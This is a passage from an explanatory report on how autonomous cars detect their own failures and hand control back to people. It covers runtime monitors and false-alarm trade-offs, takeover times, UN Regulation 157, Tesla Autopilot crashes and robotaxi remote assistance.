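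*CorrectAD* (2025) sorts end-to-end failures in another way. It gives an AI model video from six viewpoints and the planned path, and the model classifies the cause of a collision as foreground, background or weather. This could help engineers choose new training data. But "weather" is a condition in which the system failed, much like the external causes that Banerjee and colleagues counted as machine-learning faults, and it does not explain what went wrong inside the network.

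Other designs have new components that can fail. *AgentMoT* (2026) presents an end-to-end system with three pathways for generating driving actions and an agent that makes decisions and calls on driving skills. Its developers classify errors by whether they occur in action generation, pathway choice, the agent's decisions or skill execution. In simulation, at least one pathway failed on 61 of 139 training routes, and on 32 of those routes all three failed in at least one run. Choosing better between pathways might therefore not be enough on many of the difficult routes. None of the four error categories corresponds to perception or prediction, so disengagements of such a system would be hard to compare with the Californian statistics.

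Another approach traces a plan back to the parts of the camera images that influenced it. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) applies this to three end-to-end models and uses the resulting patterns to predict collisions and errors in the planned path. If a plan to accelerate turned out not to depend on the part of the image containing the bus, engineers would have evidence of an error like a lost object. They would still need to change the image or the network and run the model again to confirm the cause.

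## How a driving system detects that it should stop or hand over

A runtime monitor is a component that checks the driving system during operation and can trigger a handover or a stop. It can easily detect a crashed program. If the planning software stops running, its messages stop, and a monitor that expects one every tenth of a second can raise an alarm almost at once. A confident wrong answer is much harder to detect, because a perception network that misses a cyclist still delivers its list of objects on time and in the correct format. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) calls such failures silent.

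To detect the missed cyclist, a monitor needs other evidence about the street or a statistical sign that the network is probably wrong. Neither is fully reliable, so the monitor also makes errors.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A missed failure is an error by the driving system that triggers no alarm. A false alarm is one triggered when nothing is wrong. The monitor's detection rate is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of scenes without a failure that do. Because scenes without a failure are far more common, a low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms.

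The more reliable a driving system is, the more accurate its monitor has to be. If a monitor checks 1,000 scenes an hour, wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them and stops the car at every alarm, it causes one needless shutdown an hour. The TUM van had about four genuine faults an hour, so most alarms would still be correct if the monitor detected most of the faults. Waymo averaged 19,234 test miles per disengagement in 2025, or about 770 hours at 25 mph, so the same monitor would cause about 770 needless shutdowns for every recorded disengagement. For needless shutdowns to be no more frequent than disengagements, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than one scene in 770,000.

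Researchers often describe a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen scene the system handles correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. AUROC does not account for how rare failures are, so a monitor with a high score may still raise too many false alarms to be usable on the road.

### Watchdogs and hardware checks

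A watchdog timer restarts whenever the program it checks sends its regular signal, and raises an alarm if it runs out. With a limit of 200 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels less than 3 metres before the alarm. A watchdog detects nearly every complete program crash, but only after it has happened. False alarms occur when a busy processor sends the signal late.

The check covers only the signal's timing, not its content, so it can miss a program that has frozen while a separate part of it keeps sending the signal, or one that keeps sending the same outdated list of objects. An alarm also doesn't restore what has failed. When the TUM van's software lost its connection to the vehicle in mid-turn, a watchdog could have reported the loss within a fraction of a second, but someone still had to steer.

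Other simple checks compare a measurement with a fixed limit. Kuhn's 2022 thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, gives the examples of a minimum distance to other vehicles and a minimum quality of sensor data. Measuring image quality may require a learned model. One network that Kuhn describes distinguished overexposed camera images from normal ones with 97 per cent accuracy, but a developer would need another network for each additional defect.

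### Checks for contradictions

A plausibility check compares two sources of information about the same thing and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set amount. Both sources may be sensors, as when the lidar registers a solid shape where the camera-based detector detects nothing. One source may instead be a map, in which case the check raises an alarm if the map shows a traffic light at a junction and the classifier finds none. Comparison with a map could have caught the green light that the TUM van failed to detect, but not the red lights that it classified as green, because a map doesn't record a signal's current colour.

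A third comparison is between changes in the object list and what is physically possible. A bus cannot vanish from the lane ahead in a tenth of a second, so if it disappears from the list that quickly, that suggests an error. However, false objects also disappear suddenly when the software correctly discards them, and a monitor with this rule would raise an alarm each time.

Engineers can also compare two complete driving models. In an experiment that Kuhn recounts, Fridman and colleagues ran a Tesla's Autopilot alongside a steering network they had trained, and treated a large difference between the two steering angles as a warning. They predicted Autopilot's disengagements five seconds ahead with 90 per cent accuracy. The method requires two good models of different design, and the models may not disagree when one of them is wrong. In Kuhn's comparison, his own monitors outperformed the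 method by at least 33 per cent.

### Checks on the operational design domain

The monitor compares the car's position and speed, the time of day, the weather and the state of the road with the limits of the car's design domain. Where the limit is a place on a map, the monitor can warn early. If an approved stretch of motorway ends in 2 km, a car at 100 km/h has 72 seconds to prepare. An outdated map can cause a false alarm or let the car leave its design domain undetected.

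Weather and roadworks are less predictable, and the car usually has to recognise them with its own perception system. A fog limit, for example, is only as reliable as the car's estimate of visibility, which may come from the same cameras that the fog impairs. A domain check also cannot cover conditions that the designers did not anticipate.

The safety-monitor architecture in the report by Bloomfield and colleagues has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The separation is sensible because a car can be in the conditions it was designed for, with all its hardware working, and still accelerate towards a bus, in which case only a check on behaviour could stop it.

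### Measures of uncertainty

A neural network usually attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each object it detects. Networks can give high scores to wrong answers, so a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 per cent chance of being correct. Engineers can calibrate the scores on data with known answers, so that about 90 per cent of the detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. After calibration, a particular detection with a high score may still be wrong.

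Another approach is to measure how much several answers differ. In a deep ensemble, engineers train perhaps five copies of a network from different random starting points and feed each the same image. A wide spread in their outputs suggests uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train because it uses a single network, which engineers run up to 100 times with random parts switched off. According to Kuhn, one team used dropout to predict 73 per cent of crashes in a simulator three seconds ahead, and another used an ensemble to detect 97.5 per cent of planned paths that would have led to a crash. Those results are hard to judge without their false-alarm rates, since a monitor that always raises an alarm detects every failure.

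A detector's uncertainty about the objects it detects does little to reveal the ones it misses, which may have no score at all. Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether the confidence scores of CenterPoint, a lidar detector, could reveal that it had missed a road user. The AUROC was 0.436, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects overall, and therefore have a higher top confidence score.

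Confidence worked much better in one of Kuhn's experiments, which used it to predict how well a detector would perform on a whole camera image or lidar scan. The AUROC was 0.96 for the camera and 0.83 for the lidar. Confidence scores may therefore be a reasonable way to tell that a detector is performing poorly on an image overall, but not that it has missed a single pedestrian.

### Inputs unlike the training data

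Networks often fail on things that were not in their training data, so a monitor can look for unfamiliar inputs. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the scene is new.

Kuhn describes an experiment in which Richter and Roy used an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar surroundings in a small autonomous car driving along corridors. The autoencoder detected every new corridor, and the car avoided collisions by slowing down. But the new buildings often looked drastically different, down to the colour of the floor, whereas novelty on a road is more often one strange object in an otherwise ordinary scene. Kuhn also cites a comparison of methods on standard image collections in which none detected unfamiliar images accurately.

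A system can also handle an unfamiliar input correctly and make an error on a familiar one. For example, a car may drive safely past a statue unlike anything in its training data, then miss an ordinary pedestrian behind a parked van. Yatbaz and colleagues measured how far each lidar frame lay from the 50 most similar frames without a missed object. When used to detect frames with a missed object, this distance had an AUROC of 0.617. To detect 95 per cent of those frames, the monitor had to flag 87 per cent of the frames without a missed object.

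### Models that learn from past failures

Engineers can also train a monitor on the driving system's record of failures. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, argued that failures cluster in places such as complex intersections. They recorded where a driving model's output differed from human drivers' actions, then trained a second model to predict those differences. The second model predicted large steering differences two seconds ahead.

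In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2020), Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues applied the idea to real disengagements of BMW test cars. They combined camera images with the car's speed, steering and acceleration to predict failures seven seconds ahead, with more than 85 per cent accuracy and a 20 per cent false-alarm rate. In his thesis, Kuhn added the car's planned paths because they change more erratically before a disengagement. The full monitor averages the failure probabilities from three networks, one for each type of data. It detected over 86 per cent of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15 per cent.

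The test was much easier than real driving in one respect, because half of its cases ended in a disengagement. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements and added the same number of uneventful ten-second stretches. In such a sample, about 85 per cent of the alarms would be correct. If a car disengaged once an hour, a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent across the hour's 360 ten-second stretches would produce about 54 false alarms for each disengagement. Fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms would then be correct.

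Kuhn's analysis of the errors suggests that the network that used only the car's motion had learned to treat low speed as a sign of trouble. It tended to raise false alarms when the car was driving slowly and to miss failures at higher speeds. It also had difficulty with left turns. Even the combined monitor missed about a tenth of disengagements, and Kuhn expects that some, such as those after a pedestrian suddenly steps out, will remain unpredictable.

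Kuhn's training data labels each takeover by the safety driver as a failure, which takes no extra work because the driver has to be there anyway. But drivers make mistakes, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that these introduce both false positives and false negatives into disengagement data. If the driver overlooks an error, the recording may enter the training set as an example of successful driving, and a monitor can then learn to ignore the same errors that people miss.

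Yatbaz and colleagues avoided this problem by using human annotations of every road user in the recordings. Their monitor, TRIM, summarises the activity inside the CenterPoint detector over four successive lidar frames and estimates whether it has missed any road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead. TRIM's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only one frame. A related version that predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead did almost as well as one that detected them in the current frame, though this may be partly because misses often last for several frames.

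End-to-end systems offer fewer outputs to check, but their internal data can still help predict failures. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a small monitor on a driving model's internal data about other road users, the car itself and the map. The monitor predicted serious failures two seconds ahead with an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a check on consistency over time.

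A monitor may not need access to a model's internals to predict its errors. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) tested monitors that predict large errors in the path planned by VAD, an end-to-end driving model. A monitor that used VAD's internal data had an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path had an AUROC of 0.924. The result was similar for a network that draws road maps, where the scores were 0.780 and 0.825. Outsiders may therefore be able to build good monitors, provided they can record what the car does and plans.

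### Where to set the threshold

Most of these monitors produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for TRIM on its test recordings, which contain about 50 minutes of driving. The counts are calculated from the published rates and rounded.

| Detection rate | Frames with a missed object that TRIM flags (of 918) | Sound frames that TRIM flags (of 5,101) | False-alarm rate |
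|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 460 | 1,220 | 24% |
| 80% | 730 | 2,560 | 50% |
| 90% | 830 | 3,270 | 64% |
| 95% | 870 | 3,870 | 76% |

Even at the least sensitive of these settings, TRIM wrongly flags about 24 frames a minute. No car could stop that often, though many of these frames are probably consecutive and would count as one alarm. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a supporting signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

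A threshold can look more practical in testing than it is. *EvoEye* (2026), which tests a monitor on the full Apollo driving system, sets thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1 and 5 per cent. These rates are reasonable for comparing monitors, but if they applied to each of the 1,000 scenes in the earlier example, they would produce 10 or 50 false alarms an hour.

*BATON* (2026), a benchmark based on everyday driving with driver assistance, uses a more practical measure. It counts how many driver takeovers each model predicts within a fixed number of false alarms per hour. With one false alarm an hour, the best model predicted only 28 per cent of takeovers. The median warning time was 3 seconds, the longest the test allowed.

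*BATON* also evaluates a predictor already in use, the Openpilot driving model's estimate of its own probability of disengagement. Openpilot scored 0.29 in average precision, while a simple model trained for the benchmark scored 0.77 and guessing would score about 0.12. The comparison covers few routes, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Engineers can also reduce false alarms by requiring the warning to persist. Kuhn averaged his motion-based monitor's output over three seconds, which raised its accuracy from 75.9 to 78.2 per cent. But this delays the response, as Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking did, and a car at 50 km/h covers 42 metres in three seconds.

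### Shared blind spots

A monitor is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the software it checks. Suppose the driving software misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor, tested separately, fails to catch one in 100 of those misses. If the failures are independent, both miss only one pedestrian in 100,000. But if low sun causes half of the software's misses and blinds the monitor's camera every time, both miss about one in 2,000, which is about 50 times as many as the separate tests suggest.

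Using a different sensor helps only to a limited extent. Kuhn tested separate camera and lidar detectors and scored how closely their detections matched the true positions of objects. On the 284 images a monitor had marked as difficult for the camera, the camera detector's score fell from 68 to 16 per cent and the lidar detector's from 73 to 58. On the 171 scans marked as difficult for the lidar, the lidar detector's score fell from 73 to 43 per cent and the camera detector's from 68 to 43. One likely reason is that an object behind a parked van is hard for both sensors to detect.

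Gaps in training data can cause the driving software and the monitor to make the same mistake, even when their sensors differ. If neither has encountered a certain kind of vehicle, both may treat it as background. According to TUM's press release on the BMW research, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, the monitor can predict a failure only if similar situations have occurred before. Recordings from a whole fleet would cover more situations, but each type of failure would still have to happen at least once before the monitor could learn from it.

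Monitors that read the driving network's internal data are especially vulnerable to this problem. If a pedestrian does not appear in the lidar data, the network cannot detect them, and its internal data contains no sign of them for a monitor such as TRIM to analyse.

### How the threshold changes the reported rate

Changing the monitor's threshold can change the disengagement rate even if the driving software stays the same, as can changing the route or using more cautious safety drivers. Suppose a test car drives 10,000 miles at 25 mph and its monitor checks 1,000 scenes an hour, or 400,000 in all. The driving software makes 20 errors that require a takeover, and the safety driver catches every one that the monitor misses.

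| Threshold | Errors the monitor detects | Errors the driver catches | False alarms | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 2 | 400 | 420 | 24 |
| Medium | 14 | 6 | 40 | 60 | 167 |
| High | 8 | 12 | 4 | 24 | 417 |

The rate improves seventeenfold from the first row to the last, although the car drives equally badly in all three. The system starts nearly all of the disengagements in the first row but only half in the last. In a driverless car, the errors in the driver's column would go undetected. The car with the high threshold would shut down only 12 times, the fewest of the three, but would have the most undetected errors.

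Changing the threshold for disengagement can also distort trends. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and used them to forecast later ones. If a company raised its threshold halfway through such a period, the resulting fall in disengagements would appear in the models as an improvement in reliability.

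## Handing control to a person in the vehicle

When a runtime monitor detects a fault in time, someone or something still has to take over the driving. In a test car, or in a Level 3 car on a motorway, this is usually the person behind the wheel. How long they need depends largely on what they were doing before the alarm. The takeover times in the Californian reports come from trained drivers whose job was to watch the road.

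### The parts of a takeover

Suppose an owner is reading e-mail in a Level 3 car at 100 km/h, about 28 metres per second, when mud covers the front camera. The software has to detect the fault and sound an alarm. The owner has to look up, work out what the traffic is doing, and steer or brake, and then the vehicle has to respond. These steps can overlap or happen in a different order. For example, a startled person may grab the wheel before understanding the situation.

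California's old disengagement reports included a reaction time, measured from the alert until the test driver took manual control. This table uses invented durations to show how much of a takeover that definition can leave out.

| Stage | Time | Distance at 100 km/h | Part of the published reaction time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault arises and the software detects it | 1.0 s | 28 m | No |
| The alarm sounds and the owner looks up | 0.8 s | 22 m | Yes |
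| She takes the wheel and the system switches off | 1.2 s | 33 m | Yes |
| She works out what is happening and presses the brake | 2.0 s | 56 m | No |
| The brakes build up force | 0.3 s | 8 m | No |

The log would record a reaction time of 2 seconds, but the car would have travelled 147 metres in 5.3 seconds before it began to slow. It would need another 55 metres to stop under hard braking.

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the published reaction times exclude the time taken to detect the fault. They call the sum of detection and reaction time the "action window", and they attribute both Mountain View crashes they describe to how little time was left after the fault became apparent.

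If the person notices the problem first, there is no alarm from which to time the takeover. According to Lv and colleagues, Nissan entered 0 seconds for every takeover its drivers started. The published times therefore cover only disengagements started by the system. These made up about one in seven of the disengagements reported for 2022 and 2023.

### How fast test drivers reacted

Banerjee and colleagues found a mean reaction time of 0.85 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 24 metres. Dixit and colleagues found a mean of about 0.83 seconds at both Google and Mercedes-Benz, the only companies that gave exact times suitable for analysis. The two results are not independent, because Dixit and colleagues used the first year of the reports that Banerjee and colleagues used.

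Lv and colleagues list the times by company for that first year. They replace the companies' names with letters, but readers can use their references to match the letters to the companies. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Company | Shortest | Mean | Longest | Distance at 100 km/h in the longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.20 s | 0.84 s | 2.20 s | 61 m |
| Mercedes-Benz | 0.00 s | 0.86 s | 7.95 s | 221 m |
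| Nissan | Under 1 s | Under 1 s | 4.00 s | 111 m |
| Delphi | Under 1 s | Under 1 s | Under 1 s | Under 28 m |
| Volkswagen | 0.00 s | 3.06 s | 21.00 s | 583 m |

Volkswagen's row omits three values that Lv and colleagues treated as outliers: 29 seconds, 737 seconds and 14,284 seconds (almost four hours). Banerjee and colleagues suspected that the last was a measurement error but could not confirm it. The 0.85 seconds they describe as the average for all manufacturers cannot include this value, because 14,284 seconds would add 2.7 seconds to the mean even if spread over all 5,324 disengagements in their analysis.

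The other times are not strictly comparable either, since the companies had no standard way of measuring them. Delphi's operators kept one hand on the steering wheel and the other on the switch that turned the automation off, so their reaction times of less than a second are unsurprising. Bosch gave no times because, it explained, a driver can resume control without making any movement that the car can measure. The reaction times of exactly zero in two of the rows probably reflect rounding or a driver who had already begun to act.

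Both research teams compare their mean reaction times with an earlier study of braking, in which drivers of test vehicles took 0.82 seconds to react. Drivers in their own cars took about 0.27 seconds longer, which Banerjee and colleagues add to get 1.09 seconds for an ordinary driver. They conclude that people in automated cars must stay as alert as people who are driving. That seems right for test cars, but the similar averages support it only weakly. A braking test normally requires the driver to notice a hazard, whereas the Californian reaction times were measured from when the alarm had already drawn attention to one.

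### Whether drivers relax as the system improves

Banerjee and colleagues also found that reaction times rose with the number of miles a company had driven. The correlation was 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Dixit and colleagues had found correlations of 0.16 and 0.12 in the first year's data. Banerjee and colleagues infer that drivers become less alert as the system improves, while Dixit and colleagues attribute the slower reactions to growing trust.

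These are very weak relationships. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that goes with the other variable, which here is less than 4 per cent for Waymo and about 1 per cent for Mercedes-Benz. If Waymo's reaction times had a standard deviation of half a second, an increase of one standard deviation in mileage would go with a delay of about a tenth of a second, or less than 3 metres at 100 km/h. The correlations are statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but several others remain:

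- The miles belong to the company rather than the driver. Someone who joined Waymo's test team in the last month would count as having all of its earlier mileage behind them.
- The alarms may have changed. If engineers fixed the most urgent faults first, drivers would have had less reason to hurry later on.
- The roads may have changed too. Dixit and colleagues found that the most common reaction time was 0.37 seconds on city streets and 0.79 seconds on highways and motorways, although the difference between the means was not significant.
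- A slower takeover may be a better one, if the driver used the extra time to check the mirrors.

Dixit and colleagues also found that months with more automatic disengagements per mile had more manual ones, with a correlation of 0.73. They interpret this as drivers losing trust after seeing the system fail. But the data come from only two companies, Mercedes-Benz and Google, and Mercedes-Benz had far higher rates of both kinds. Pooling their data would produce a strong correlation even if no driver's trust had changed.

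The idea that people relax is still plausible, given that the safety driver in Tempe was watching a television show. To test it properly, researchers would need to know each driver's hours with the system, how urgent each alarm was and where the driver was looking.

### Ordinary drivers

Drivers without a test driver's training and duties generally take longer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies, most of them in simulators. The average takeover time was a little under 3 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels roughly 75 metres. People were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet or looking at some other task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the alarm used sound or vibration instead of only a light. Where the mean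 was longer, the spread was also wider, so a condition that slows the typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers even more.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to resume control when they felt ready, without any urgency. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and at 100 km/h the slowest driver would have covered more than 700 metres. The median was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading. These times show how long people take when they aren't rushed, which is a reasonable guide for a planned handover at the end of an approved stretch of road, but they don't show how fast the drivers could have reacted.

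*Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023) followed 14 people who each drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a Level 2 system, for a month. In 265 disengagements started by the system, drivers took over in 2.4 seconds on average if they had been driving hands-free and in 1.8 seconds if they already had a hand on the wheel. But the alarm drew their eyes away from the road and towards the instrument panel, and about 6 seconds passed before their gaze began to return, so for part of that time they were steering without looking properly at the road.

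Reaction time does not measure this part of a takeover. This part also makes the choice of alarm important, because reading a warning takes drivers' attention off the traffic just when they need to watch it. A Level 3 owner who had not been watching the road would probably do worse than these drivers.

The failure predictor tested on BMW's cars gave seven seconds' warning. That is longer than the median takeover time in either of Eriksson and Stanton's conditions, but their slowest driver took more than three times as long as the warning.

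### The takeover request in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. These are Level 3 systems for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation has applied since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original text capped speed at 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes while bringing themselves to a stop.

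The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The reason for the demand determines when the car must issue it and how long the car must wait for a response.

| Reason | When the request must start | When the car may begin to stop if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| An event known in advance, such as a motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event | After at least 10 s |
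| An unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings | On detection | After at least 10 s |
| A failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection | After at least 10 s |
| A severe failure, such as a loss of power | Immediately on detection | Immediately |

At 100 km/h, a car travels 278 metres in 10 seconds. The regulation only limits how soon the car may stop waiting for the driver, and does not guarantee 10 seconds of warning. For an event known in advance, the lead time is longer. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and then needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the normal deceleration limit for this manoeuvre. The request must therefore come more than 500 metres before the exit.

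An unplanned event can give much less warning. If the cameras detect that the lane markings end 50 metres ahead, a car at 100 km/h gets there in less than 2 seconds. The system has to keep driving throughout the request, so it must drive for at least 8 more seconds without markings. Arguably, the weakest point of a Level 3 handover is that the software that has just reached its limit remains in control until a person is ready. A designer therefore has to leave some margin between the conditions that trigger a request and the conditions in which the software fails.

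The takeover request starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Within 4 seconds it must escalate and include something the driver can feel, such as a tug of the seat belt. A film playing on the car's own screen stops as soon as the request starts, but the car cannot interrupt a driver who is using a phone or reading a book. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which the driver can interrupt by taking over. Once the car has stopped, the system stays off until someone restarts the vehicle.

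The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver can respond, by monitoring at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements. If it hasn't confirmed two of them within the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning has no effect for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. In the worst case, a driver could be unconscious for 55 seconds before the car begins its stop. At 95 km/h, the car would travel about 1.5 kilometres in that time with no human fallback. This is probably acceptable while the system is working, but not if it needs the driver's help before the stop begins.

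A driver can hold the wheel without understanding the road. If a driver responds to a takeover request only by taking hold of the wheel, the rules therefore let the system hand over control only after it confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking ahead or in the mirrors. A deliberate steering movement can also end the automation. Checking gaze is better than checking the hands alone, though someone can look straight at the traffic and still need a few seconds to make sense of it.

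The regulation has a separate rule for imminent collisions. If braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a crash, the system has to brake hard or swerve by itself, and it may not stop this manoeuvre until the danger has passed or the driver switches the system off. A car approved under the regulation therefore can't respond to an obstacle just ahead by handing control to the driver.

### The cars sold with Level 3

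Few private owners have received such a request, and the number of new cars that can issue one is shrinking. Mercedes-Benz introduced its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in 2021, and it eventually worked at up to 95 km/h on selected roads. According to *Mercedes’in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, which worked at up to 60 km/h. The UN regulation requires an automatic lane change during a stop only above 60 km/h.

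BMW and Mercedes have since left Level 3 out of their updated flagship models. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that BMW dropped it from the 7 Series citing weak demand, but is continuing development. The option had cost 6,000 euros. BMW also told journalists that the technology was expensive to develop and get approved, according to the Polish news site Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, reports that Mercedes's Drive Pilot worked in the United States only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Customers paid $2,500 a year for it. A Mercedes spokesperson told reporters to expect a more useful system within two or three years.

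None of these accounts cites dangerous handovers as a reason. But the rules that make a Level 3 handover safer also help make the product expensive and slow, since the car must drive itself for at least 10 more seconds after signalling the driver to take over. Most of the evidence about such takeovers will probably still come from simulators, because so few owners use Level 3 systems.

The replacements are Level 2 systems that can work at higher speeds or in cities. Under the UN's separate rules for driver assistance, published in EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible. A takeover depends on the driver noticing the problem, and no regulation guarantees them 10 seconds to respond.

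Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's 2026 rules for fully driverless systems instead require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation is number 185, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

### Control released in the last second

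In June 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration described 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles while using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

A handover one second before impact is too late to be useful to any driver. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and is one second from a parked fire engine when the system hands over control. A driver who reacts in 0.85 seconds, the mean for professional test drivers, has 0.15 seconds left to brake. Braking at 7 m/s² for that long reduces the speed by about 4 km/h, so the car hits the fire engine at about 96 km/h. An ordinary driver with a takeover time of 2 or 3 seconds would hit it before starting to brake.

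Autopilot's drivers were responsible for watching the road throughout, so in principle they did not need a handover. In the crashes where the agency had video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. A car at 100 km/h travels 222 metres in that time, four times the distance it needs to stop. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before the collision. The larger failure was therefore that neither the system nor the driver responded during those 8 seconds, and Autopilot released control after the chance to avoid the crash had mostly gone.

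The finding does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off just before a crash so that the company could say it was not in use, as some commentators have suggested. The software may have detected the obstacle only at the last moment and had no plan for it. Automatic emergency braking, which intervened in about half of the crashes, may have cancelled Autopilot when it took over the brakes. Some drivers may have switched Autopilot off by braking or steering just before impact. An average also hides differences between the 16 cars. To settle the question, investigators would need each car's log of what triggered the release and the code that governs it. Switching off just before impact would do little to keep a crash out of the federal statistics, because the agency's reporting order covers crashes in which a driver-assistance system was active at any time in the preceding 30 seconds.

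In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States and updated their software with more prominent alerts and stricter checks on the driver's attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, concluding that the system did too little to keep drivers engaged, given what it allowed them to do. The agency immediately opened another investigation into whether the recall had fixed the problem, partly because cars with the new software were still crashing.

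## Robotaxis that stop in the road

A driverless taxi that can't continue stays where it stopped until its software, a remote assistant or someone at the scene gets it moving. San Francisco has an unusually full public record of such stops because the city's fire, transit and emergency departments have described them to state regulators.

### Early complaints in San Francisco

Cruise and Waymo operated driverless cars in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023. In the months before August 2023, officials from the city's transport and fire departments recorded dozens of times when an autonomous car stopped unexpectedly and held up traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Fortune (2025) reports that the officials complained of abrupt and inexplicable stops.

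Those cases can't give a reliable rate of stops, since city staff recorded only the ones that people reported. They are also weak evidence about causes, because a bystander can't easily tell a car with a broken sensor from one that is waiting for advice or can't get past another robotaxi.

San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected to a blanket approval that would let Waymo alone decide how far to extend its service area, hours and fleet. It told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, that the city did not oppose a commercial Waymo service.

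The CPUC approved wider paid services for Cruise and Waymo on 10 August 2023. The next night, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said the crowd at a large music festival had strained the mobile-phone network and delayed the company's connection to its cars. On that account, the network caused the stoppage, rather than a misjudgement of the traffic, but Cruise had designed cars that could get stuck when the connection was slow. Its taxis left the streets after a serious crash that October, so the later San Francisco figures are mainly about Waymo.

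### How remote assistance works

Companies use remote assistance to get a hesitant car moving without sending anyone to it. Waymo explained its procedure in a letter of February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with replies from other companies. Suppose a Waymo taxi comes up behind a lorry that is unloading in its lane:

1. The driving system sends a request because the situation is ambiguous. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed.
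2. Waymo's software passes the request to a free assistant with the right certification for that type of question. Assistants don't watch particular cars and wait for trouble.
3. The assistant looks at the scene. At Motional, assistants see the view from the car's exterior cameras and sensors but not the cabin. Waymo's assistants also check whether a car is occupied or clean.
4. The assistant answers a question or suggests a path, in this case around the lorry.
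5. The driving system checks the suggestion against what its own sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. Waymo gives the example of a car that put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Waymo says that the driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before an assistant replies, so a slow reply usually does no harm. A request leads to a stoppage only when the car will not move without the answer.

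If advice isn't enough, Waymo's Event Response Team takes over. This group of senior assistants in the United States deals with collisions, speaks to passengers and the police, and arranges towing. It also has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move from the edge of a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h), though Waymo said the team had never used it outside training. Otherwise, someone has to go to the car and drive it away.

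Tesla gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does. As a last resort, they may drive a stranded car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), so that it does not have to wait for a field worker or a police officer. This could shorten some stoppages, but it makes the car's safety depend on the quality of the connection in a way that Waymo's method does not.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

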